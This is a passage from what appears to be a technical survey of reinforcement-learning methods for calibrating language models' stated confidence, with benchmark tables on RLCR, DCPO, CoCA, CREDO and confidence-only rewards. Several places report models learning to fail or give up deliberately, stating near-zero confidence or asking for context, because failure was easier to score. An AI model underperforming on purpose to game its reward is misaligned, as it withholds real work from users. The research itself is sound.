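| RLCR | 65.3% | 67.2% | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 67.6% | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| CoCA | 63.6% | 65.1% | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 64.8% | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| C3RL | 65.6% | 66.2% | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

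Discrimination improved clearly under every method. ECE improved a lot under RLCR and C3RL but only a little under the others. CalibSFT roughly doubled the number of different confidence values per question during training, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation. CARE uses diversity rewards to reduce the same clustering of confidence values during reinforcement learning instead of before it.

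The supervised stage isn't enough by itself. On GSM8K, where the model is right about 95% of the time, CalibSFT alone raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.31, presumably because the balanced examples taught the model to report low confidence far too often for such easy questions. RLCR training afterwards brought ECE back to 0.03. Preparing the supervised stage also took a lot of sampling, with more than 1.8 million responses.

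### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that in an overconfident model, the update that raises accuracy partly opposes the update that improves calibration. Suppose a model is right half the time and states a confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.8. Training for accuracy makes the correct responses more common, and those have the higher stated confidence. When accuracy reaches 60%, average confidence has risen to 0.82, although an overconfident model needs to lower it.

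Their proof expresses this as an inner product, which is negative when two directions oppose each other:

−(slope of the calibration loss) × (covariance of correctness and confidence)

The slope is positive when average confidence exceeds accuracy, and the covariance is positive when correct responses tend to have higher confidence. If both hold, the product is negative.

This result is narrow because the calculation holds fixed the accuracy that confidence is supposed to match. Raising accuracy conflicts with lowering average confidence, but it can still reduce the calibration error. In the example, accuracy rises by 0.10 and average confidence by 0.02, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22. Confidence always lies between 0 and 1, so making correct responses more common can't raise average confidence faster than it raises accuracy.

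The argument is also compatible with the proof that RLCR's reward is highest for a model that is both accurate and calibrated, because that proof concerns the best possible policy. Ma and colleagues analyze the direction of an update from an overconfident starting point. When confidence matches accuracy, the slope in their formula is zero and the conflict disappears. A model could therefore reach that optimum with enough training, yet lose some accuracy in a run that stops after 120 steps.

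DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization) avoids the conflict by giving each part of the response its own reward. The reward for the reasoning and answer is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for the stated confidence falls in proportion to its distance from a target, which is a weighted average of the group's accuracy and the response's own correctness. Group accuracy is a steadier target than a single response's correctness because averaging eight independent results cuts the variance to an eighth. DCPO computes a separate advantage from each reward and applies it only to the tokens in that part of the response.

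Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, with its thinking mode off, on the DeepScaleR maths problems. The table shows averages over five sets of competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, target is group accuracy alone | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, target is own correctness alone | 58.7% | 0.138 |
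| DCPO without separate advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO was the most accurate and the best calibrated. But DCPO without separate advantages had a much higher ECE than RLCR, which also uses a single reward, so combining accuracy and calibration in one reward can't be the whole cause of poor calibration. The accuracy comparison also depends on the prompt. The GRPO model scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence, about the same as DCPO, and 57.4% when it did. RLCR scored less than one point below that 57.4%.

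Two later studies reran these methods on the same model and training problems, with different test sets. Wang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from the joint reward, with RLCR scoring 65.3%, DCPO 64.7% and correctness-only training 64.2%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did find a loss, with RLCR scoring 68.2%, DCPO 72.2% and GRPO 70.6%, averaged over three training runs each. But DCPO was worse calibrated than RLCR in that study, with an ECE of 0.217 compared with 0.159, and 0.153 compared with 0.075 on code. The evidence that separate rewards protect accuracy is therefore mixed, and the evidence that they improve calibration is weaker.

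DCPO may leave confidence miscalibrated partly because it uses absolute distance. Ma and colleagues' proof that confidence will match accuracy assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and absolute distance isn't one. Suppose the model solves a question 60% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right. If the target is an equally weighted average of the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the model's accuracy on the question (0.60), it is 0.80 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones. A confidence of 0.80 minimises the average absolute distance because more than half the targets are 0.80, whereas the average squared distance is smallest at 0.60, the model's actual accuracy.

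### Which tokens earned the reward?

A single reward also doesn't separate the credit due to each part of a response. For example, a group of eight rollouts under RLCR might include six correct answers with confidence 0.9, one correct answer with confidence 0.3, and one wrong answer with confidence 0.9. Their rewards are 0.99, 0.51 and −0.81, respectively, and the group mean is about 0.71. The correct answer with confidence 0.3 gets a reward below the mean, so training makes its solution less probable.

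Separate advantages fix this for the solution, but we still have to choose which rollouts to compare the confidence block with. The confidence that scores best depends on whether the solution was correct, so Pavlenko and colleagues compare each confidence only with others whose solutions had the same outcome. The table shows how this changes the advantages for four rollouts scored with the Brier rule, without dividing by the standard deviation.

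| Rollout | Reward | Advantage against all four | Advantage against same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| Correct, 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.03 | −0.08 |
| Wrong, 0.3 | −0.09 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Wrong, 0.7 | −0.49 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

The confidence of 0.6 after a correct solution gets a positive advantage when compared with the whole group, but only because one of the wrong solutions received so little reward. Its advantage is negative when it is compared only with the other correct solution.

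To check the method, Pavlenko and colleagues took solutions to 100 maths problems, sampled 32 confidence blocks after each one, and used the average reward as a reference. Comparing rewards only among rollouts with the same outcome came closest to the advantages calculated from that reference. This comparison needs enough correct and wrong rollouts in each group. If only one rollout is wrong, the average for wrong rollouts is that rollout's own reward, so its advantage is zero and a confident mistake is not penalised. They used groups of 32 rollouts.

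The gains over RLCR were modest. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5 3B had an ECE of 0.030, compared with 0.059 under RLCR, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 67.9% compared with 68.7%. For the 7B base model, the two methods were nearly equal on MATH-500, and RLCR was better calibrated on three years of AIME problems, with an ECE of 0.092 compared with 0.126.

A clearer advantage of separate blocks is that they allow more choice of scoring rule. When Pavlenko and colleagues put a logarithmic score into a single combined reward, the model often learned to refuse to answer and state a very low confidence. With separate blocks, the solution block gets no reward for being predictably wrong, which removes the incentive to give up. The 7B model then reached 76.7% accuracy with an ECE of 0.03 using the logarithmic score, but it needed 1,024 training steps. After 512 steps its accuracy was 69.7%, compared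 with 75.1% for separate blocks with the Brier score.

### Stating confidence before the answer

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCA (Co-optimized Confidence and Answers), which also uses separate rewards but has the model state its confidence before it answers. The natural target for that confidence is therefore the model's success rate on the question. CoCA estimates this rate from the group of sampled answers and penalizes the squared distance between it and the stated confidence.

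CoCA keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but the division should do less harm here. When stated confidences are tightly clustered, the division pushes them up if the target is above the cluster more often than below it, so training settles near the median target. CoCA's target is a group's success rate, whose median is usually close to the true rate, whereas the median of a single yes-or-no outcome is 0 or 1.

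CoCA's main benefit is speed. It gives its confidence after about 10 tokens, so a system can send a hard question to a stronger model before generating an answer. On maths, RLCR needed 840 tokens on average, and a majority vote over several samples needed more than 9,500. But CoCA can't use information from the attempt to set its confidence. CoCA's AUROC on maths was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for RLCR, although it ranked answers slightly better on code and factual questions.

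To test the separate rewards, Li and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, on maths with one combined reward for the whole response:

| Test | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, combined | ECE, separate | ECE, combined | AUROC, separate | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 49.9% | 52.8% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Code | 77.5% | 77.4% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Factual questions | 29.0% | 29.2% | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

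The combined reward did better than separate rewards on every measure in maths, the training subject, but separate rewards did much better on code. If shared credit were the main obstacle to calibration, separating it should have helped most in maths.

CoCA also tried training first for accuracy and then for confidence alone. Responses became very short. In one example the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and then asked for more context instead of solving a simple vector problem. It had learned to fail because failing made its success rate easy to predict. *Rewarding Doubt* trains confidence alone without this problem because the answer is already fixed when the model states its confidence. In CoCA the model answers after stating its confidence, so the answer needs its own reward throughout training.

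### Reading confidence without a written number

Fan and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to the model sampling its stated confidence as text, which adds noise. If a model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time after the same solution, its expected Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote the average, 0.7. This extra penalty equals the variance of the stated number. Sampling also gives training less information, because the reward scores only the sampled number and doesn't indicate which nearby number would have scored better.

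Their method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has answered and written a short analysis of its uncertainty, CREDO reads the probabilities of the two tokens and calculates

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

This value changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can directly reduce its squared distance from a target, as in ordinary supervised learning. The target is the same kind of mix that DCPO uses. Every rollout shows whether confidence should go up or down, so the model doesn't have to sample a rare number first.

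CREDO also uses the confidence to train the answer. It gives more weight to rollouts where confidence doesn't match the outcome, such as confident errors and unexpected successes. The table shows maths results for Qwen3 8B, with one training run per version. With the last three versions, Fan and colleagues try to separate the effect of the two tokens from that of the direct training.

| Confidence from | How training reaches it | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
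|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number (RLCR) | Reward | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.84 |
| Written number (DCPO) | Reward | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.85 |
| Two tokens (CREDO) | Directly | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.93 |
| Two tokens | Reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.87 |
| Average over possible digits | Directly | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.67 |
| Extra output layer on a GRPO model | Directly | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.90 |

The two tokens did not work well without direct training, and direct training on the probabilities of ordinary digits did worse than RLCR. The extra output layer, which learns to predict correctness without influencing the answers, came close to CREDO's calibration on maths, but on code its ECE was 0.125, compared with 0.052 for CREDO. Much of CREDO's higher accuracy comes from weighting the rollouts, since accuracy on maths fell to 72.1% without it.

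Existing models also have more information about whether their answers are correct than they express in their written confidence. Fan and colleagues took the trained GRPO model and replaced each sampled confidence number with the average over the digits the model could have written. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.89 without further training, while ECE barely moved, from 0.174 to 0.170. Removing the sampling noise improved the ranking, but the numbers stayed too high because the model had not been trained to lower them.

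CREDO's finer confidence scale matters to anyone who sets a confidence threshold. On maths, it offered 372 possible cut-offs, compared with 15 for RLCR. But CREDO expresses confidence only as a pair of token probabilities, so an application that receives only text can't use it unless the provider calculates the number and passes it on.

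## Can confidence replace the checker?

All the rewards described so far use the correct answer at some stage. Even CREDO, which computes confidence from token probabilities, trains that confidence on marked answers. But correct answers can be expensive to collect. If a model's confident answers are usually right, a developer could drop the answer key and reward confidence alone. Several groups tried this in 2025, and their first results were surprisingly close to those of RLVR.

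### Rewards made only of confidence

Intuitor, the method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced, puts self-certainty where GRPO normally has the correctness reward. If p is the model's distribution over a vocabulary of V possible next tokens, self-certainty is the average over the response of

−(1/V) Σ ln(V × p(j))

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from a uniform distribution, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

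RENT, from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards low entropy instead. Its reward is the average over the response of

Σ p(j) ln p(j)

which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and negative otherwise.

Entropy and self-certainty can disagree about which of two distributions is more confident. In a vocabulary of four tokens, one distribution might have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and another 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001. The first has lower entropy (0.17 against 0.71) because the second splits most of its probability between two tokens. But the second has higher self-certainty (2.42 against 2.08). Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it mostly reflects how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

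RLSC uses the probability of the whole response, the product of its token probabilities, as its reward. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) derives this reward from majority voting. Its average is Σ p(y)² over all possible responses y, which is the chance that two independent samples are identical.

### How close they came to RLVR

Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with seven rollouts per question. They compared Intuitor with ordinary GRPO and, for the larger model, with a version of GRPO that treats the group's most common answer as correct. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and CRUXEval tasks require the model to give a program's output.

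| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.5B, correctness | 74.7% | 56.0% | 5.6% | 32.8% |
| 1.5B, self-certainty | 71.1% | 53.0% | 9.9% | 29.6% |
| 3B, before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| 3B, correctness | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| 3B, most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
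| 3B, self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty was two to four points behind the checker on mathematics. It did better on LiveCodeBench, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to rewarding the whole response instead of only its result. The 1.5B model's huge gains are weaker evidence of improved reasoning, because that model mostly produced repetitive text before training.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested for this kind of effect by also training models with two control rewards. One was given for any answer in the right format, correct or not, and the other was randomly set to 0 or 1 for each rollout. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. AMC is a school mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

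| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| Most common answer | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% |
| Self-certainty | 92.9% | 78.3% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 33.7% |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% |

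Rewarding confidence clearly taught this model something beyond formatting. But on every benchmark except GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the test questions, though without the answers. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward for only three of their six models. The comparison also leaves out training with a checker.

RLSC's gains look larger. Ten or twenty training steps on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500 and from 15.1% to 35.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained model often fails to function properly in their tests, so some of the improvement probably comes from better formatting. In *PACR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with a checker and Dr. GRPO, and it scored 81.8% and 45.2% on the same two benchmarks. They used their own test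 set-up and trained on MATH, but the untrained model's scores were close in the two papers.

It is also unclear how much of RLSC's gain comes from rewarding confidence. RLSC weights each response by its probability, which is about 10⁻²³ for a response of 500 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9 each. Li and colleagues recommend adding a constant such as 0.1 to each weight. The constant is so much larger than the probabilities that all samples get practically the same weight, and equal weights don't push the model in any direction on average.

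### Why it can work

Rewarding confidence makes a model's likely answers more likely, the sharpening effect that token-confidence gates also have. The clearest analysis is by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, who start with the reward that pays 1 for the group's most common answer and 0 for any other. Suppose a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its current version. If the favoured answer has probability p, the best new probability is

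p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is correct. A real training step makes only part of this change.

Suppose a model answers question A correctly 60% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered. On question B, it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time. In a group of ten rollouts that matches these rates, the checker and the majority reward give the same advantages on question A. On question B, the checker gives the right answer an advantage of +1.53 and wrong answers −0.65, while the majority reward gives the most common wrong answer +1 and the right answer −1.

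If each update doubles the odds of the favoured answer, the probabilities change as follows.

| Updates | A, right | B, favoured wrong answer | B, right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 20% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 12% | 48.9% |
| 3 | 92% | 89% | 7% | 49.5% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

Accuracy rises even though the model gets steadily worse at question B. It can rise no higher than the share of questions on which the untrained model's favoured answer is right, which is the accuracy that model would get from a majority vote over many samples. If there were two questions like B for every one like A, the same training would lower accuracy from 40% to 33%.

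Training also makes the answers less varied, which the average doesn't show. At least one of eight attempts at question B is right 94% of the time before training, but only 42% of the time after three updates. Agreement also becomes useless as a confidence score because, in the limit, it is 100% on every question. Its calibration error then equals the error rate, and its AUROC is 0.5.

He and colleagues checked the prediction on four MATH problems, training on each one alone with 1,024 rollouts per step. The answer that was most common at the start stayed the most common throughout, growing from between 7% and 15% of responses to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3 1.7B on 25 problems, one at a time, using the average log-probability of the response as the reward. The model's most likely response changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right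 to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the response that was already most likely.

Sharpening on problems the model gets wrong can still help it with others. He et al. trained a model on six problems where the most rewarded response was usually wrong, and it went from wrong to right on two problems it hadn't trained on. Sharpening had already corrected the model's answers to those two problems in the earlier experiment, however, so they were favourable test cases. Stronger evidence comes from a run on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, which still improved the score on AIME 2024. Part of the early gain therefore can't come from learning correct answers to the training questions.

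### How the training collapses

He et al. then trained Qwen3 1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using either the majority reward or correct answers. At first, the majority reward worked about as well as the checker, and sometimes better. Later, agreement among the rollouts kept rising while accuracy fell. They also tried five confidence rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Training eventually degraded in nearly every setting, and even the most stable runs collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

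How training collapses depends on the reward formula. A product of token probabilities favours short responses, because each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. At 0.95 per token, a 50-token response gets about 13 times the reward of a 100-token one. In the experiments, this reward led to overly brief answers. Averaging entropy over tokens removes the incentive to be brief but rewards repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 100 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 roughly halves the average. Models trained on the two averaged measures, entropy and log-probability, padded their responses with repetition. The decline was more gradual with self-certainty and the majority reward.

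With the majority reward, training collapsed sooner when there were more rollouts per question. Runs with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted through the training set. Extra rollouts identify the model's most common answer more reliably, but that only helps if the answer is right.

The number of training problems mattered even more. He and colleagues varied only this number, keeping every run at 600 updates. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the rollouts soon agreed on almost every problem without any loss of accuracy. They suggest that a model can overfit a few problems without changing much else, and they measured about half as much drift from the original model with 32 problems as with 512.

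Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more specific explanation. All the problems share the same parameters, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one problem can make it slightly more likely on the others. With enough problems, these changes reinforce each other until the model collapses to giving the same answer to every problem. In Ding's mathematical model, the number of problems needed for collapse falls roughly with the square of how strongly the problems are coupled. In Ding's experiment with a small language model, removing the shared direction of change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

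Confidence-only training is therefore better suited to adapting a model to a small set of questions than to general training. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then held steady on both those problems and AIME 2024.

The starting model also matters. He and colleagues measured how many steps seven models could train on the majority reward before that reward agreed with the checker on fewer than 1% of responses, a point they call the collapse step. OLMo 2 7B lasted 34 steps, Llama 3.1 8B lasted 40, and Qwen3 8B lasted 383. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary RLVR, which uses the checker. Gains on AIME 2024 ranged from 0.4 points for OLMo to 17.1 for Qwen3 8B. He and colleagues propose the collapse step as a test that takes little compute for choosing a model to train. They describe it as needing no correct answers, but their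 definition compares rewards with the correct answers, so a developer without an answer key would need some other sign of collapse.

### Results on code

Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 6,753 programming problems, using the four token-confidence measures described earlier as rewards. With the entropy reward, the model's LiveCodeBench score peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, then declined. The peak was higher than the 15.4% that GRPO with real test cases reached at step 100. With self-certainty, one of the most stable rewards in the mathematics study, the score fell to 9.3% by step 200.

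In the main comparison, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO. Repetition also increased. In some runs, responses instead grew to the 8,192-token limit. Confidence rose for both right and wrong programs and the gap between them narrowed, so the reward became a worse guide to correctness as training continued.

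When Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 16,000 tokens, rewarding this model for confidence was no better than rewarding it at random. The model scored 14.5% on LiveCodeBench with the best confidence reward, 15.2% with random rewards and 18.5% with GRPO.

Qwen3 4B was an exception. It scored 41.5% on LiveCodeBench when trained with self-certainty, compared with 34.6% with GRPO, and self-certainty kept its lead to the end of the run at step 105. Jin and colleagues suggest that confidence rewards may work without severe collapse once a model is capable enough. But the lead disappeared on a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, where the model scored 26.3% with self-certainty and 26.5% with GRPO. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, did clearly better with GRPO, so size alone doesn't explain the exception.

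Training on the test problems themselves slowed the decline but didn't stop it. That set had 279 problems, which is between the sizes at which training was stable and unstable in the mathematics study.

A short period of confidence-only training may still save some effort. Jin and colleagues took models from different points in self-certainty training and trained each with GRPO for 40 steps. The model from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as GRPO from scratch, while those from steps 80 and 105 reached 12.5% and 12.0%. A developer could therefore postpone writing test cases for the first few dozen steps, but would need some checked problems to know when to switch to GRPO.

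### Filtering by agreement

One response to these failures is to train only on questions where the model's answers mostly agree. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training on less data, distinguishes this use of confidence as a filter, which selects questions for training, from the rewards above, which compare responses to the same question.

For the two example questions, a filter with a threshold of 55% on the true agreement would keep question A and drop question B, which is ideal. In practice, agreement must be estimated from only a few samples. The next table assumes equal numbers of questions like A and B, with eight rollouts each, and uses the agreed answer as the label.

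| Rollouts that must agree | Questions kept | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 51% | 64% |
| 6 of 8 | 24% | 69% |
| 7 of 8 | 7% | 75% |
| 8 of 8 | 1% | 81% |

A loose filter trains the model on many of its own mistakes. Tightening it improves the labels slowly and discards most of the questions, starting with the hard ones, where there is most to learn. The strictest setting, which requires all eight rollouts to agree, is useless under GRPO if the same rollouts supply both the label and the training data, because every advantage is then zero. When seven agree, the update mostly pushes against the one that differs, which has an advantage of −2.65.

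No threshold can filter out an error the model makes consistently. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time, that question passes the 7-of-8 filter 94% of the time, while question A passes only 11% of the time. Strict filtering therefore selects the questions the model is sure about, and label quality depends on how often the model is sure but wrong.

A fixed threshold also lets through more wrong answers as training goes on, because sharpening raises agreement on every question. The wrong answer to question B initially passes the 7-of-8 filter 4% of the time. If its probability rises to 89%, as in the earlier table, it passes 78% of the time. Fixing the labels before training avoids this drift, but training can still fail. He et al. labelled 1,024 questions once by majority vote and made 1,024 updates with those labels. The model's answers to each question came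 to agree completely, and its accuracy on three competition exams fell to zero.

The scaling study didn't vary an agreement threshold, so these figures show only what a filter selects, not how a model trained on the selection would perform.

### Rewarding belief in a known answer

Many questions have a reference answer, such as a sentence or a short explanation, that a simple program can't match reliably. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates rewards based on such references from rewards based only on the model's certainty or agreement. One option is to reward the probability the model gives to the reference answer after writing its reasoning.

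This is still token confidence, but it measures confidence in an answer supplied by someone else. On question B, it would reward reasoning that makes the right answer more likely, however unpopular that answer is. If there is only one way to write the answer, the average reward is also the same as a checker's. Reasoning that leads to the right answer 30% of the time receives a reward of 0.3 every time, instead of 1 on some attempts and 0 on the rest, so the training signal is less noisy.

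The drawback is that the reward counts only one wording of the correct answer. If the reference is "1/2" and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "1/2" and 0.4 to "0.5", a good checker would accept both, for an average reward of 0.9, but the confidence reward gives only 0.5. Training would then teach the model to match the reference's format as well as its content.

PACR (Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward) applies the idea to each reasoning step. After each step, it adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and measures the probability of the reference answer. The gain from a step is the change in the logarithm of this probability. If the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.20, then 0.15, then 0.60, the three gains are +0.69, −0.29 and +1.39.

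The sparse version of PACR rewards the share of steps with a positive gain, here two thirds. The dense version gives each step its own advantage, based on the gains from that step onward and rescaled to between 0 and 1 within the group. Both versions also keep the ordinary correctness reward, so PACR doesn't replace the checker.

Yoon and colleagues prove that the expected gain would be zero or positive if the model chose its next step knowing the reference answer, and is zero or negative when it chooses without that knowledge. A positive gain therefore suggests that a step points towards the answer. It doesn't prove that the reasoning is good, because simply asserting the right answer would also produce a large gain. In their data, correct responses had more steps with a positive gain than wrong ones did. Among the correct responses, those that GPT-5 judged coherent had more such steps than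 those it judged spurious. A checker that reads only the answer would treat these two groups alike.

Three models were trained on MATH with Dr. GRPO, three runs each. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems. The last column leaves out AIME 2024.

| Model | Correctness only | Sparse PACR | Dense PACR | Dense gain | Dense gain without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
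| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 41.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.6% | 51.0% | 52.6% | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.6% | 55.3% | 57.6% | +3.0 | +2.1 |

For the two Qwen2.5 models, nearly all of the improvement comes from solving three or four more problems on a 30-problem exam. Qwen3 4B improved more broadly, with a gain of 8.2 points on OlympiadBench, although it lost 1.6 points on MATH-500.

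Yoon and colleagues also compared two ways of turning the gains into advantages. One subtracted the average gain of the other rollouts, which penalized steps with below-average gains, while the other used only positive advantages. The first version learned faster initially but levelled off at a lower accuracy. A step that lowers the model's confidence in the right answer may be a mistake or the start of an unfamiliar method that works.

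## Does trained confidence hold up in new domains, long answers and agents?

Most experiments so far have tested models on questions with one short answer, in the subject the models were trained on. Users also ask about other subjects, want answers several paragraphs long, and give models tools such as web search. Models trained with RLCR, RLEC, CARE, or the method from Wu and colleagues all did worse outside their training subjects.

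*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares several of these methods after training on mathematics. The "other" columns show averages over six sets of reasoning and factual questions. The classifier is again a separate model.

| Model | Confidence from | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLVR, stated | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Classifier | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
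| Qwen2.5 7B | RLCR | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RL-ARC | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | RLVR, stated | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | Classifier | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | RLCR | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | RL-ARC | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Calibration carried over to new subjects much better than discrimination did. The 7B model trained with RLCR stated lower confidence on these subjects, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 46%, its average accuracy. Qwen3 8B was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its AUROC was already 0.65 before training.

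RL-ARC asks the model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts a penalty for any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and for high reasoning confidence when the answer is wrong. With both penalties at full weight, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns the most reward when the model states 40% confidence in it. Understating confidence helps on unfamiliar subjects, where these models remain overconfident, but it would hurt a model that was already calibrated.

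### Agents that search and run code

An agent is a model that works in several steps and can use tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how two tools affect the confidence of Qwen2.5 3B. The table gives average stated confidence on questions the model got wrong in all three settings, so lower is better.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, by prompting | Tool, after RLVR |
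|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Web search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Web search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers. Running code lowered it, but the model was still almost 90% confident in its mistakes. Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like evidence. However, they tested the tools on different subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

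Researchers who trained search agents with RLCR found that the 3B model's accuracy on NQ fell to 22.3%, compared with 43.1% for a correctness-only reward. They attribute this to RLCR giving a reward of 0 to any answer with a stated confidence of 0, whether it is right or wrong. The expected reward is negative when the stated confidence is more than twice the chance of being right. A model that is right 40% of the time but states 95% therefore averages −0.14, and would do better by giving up and stating 0. Trying to answer and stating 40% would earn more than either, but the model has to learn to state its confidence accurately before it learns to give up.

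Their margin-separated reward puts a gap between right and wrong answers:

correct: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²)

wrong: −β₂c²

A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. With both weights at 0.5, the overconfident model above averages +0.33, so trying is better than giving up. The gap between these rewards doesn't completely remove the incentive to give up, because with the same weights, an attempt at 100% confidence has a negative expected reward if its chance of being right is below 25%.

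The reward is a proper scoring rule only if the two weights, β₁ and β₂, are equal. If β₂ is twice β₁, a model with a 60% chance of being correct maximizes its expected reward by stating 43% confidence. With equal weights, the reward is a constant multiple of RLCR's with a smaller Brier penalty. When both weights are 0.5, for example, the penalty is one third of the usual size, a version Xuan and colleagues tested separately. The table also includes a verified subset of SimpleQA, which was not used in training.

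| Model | Reward | Accuracy, NQ | ECE, NQ | Accuracy, SimpleQA | ECE, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
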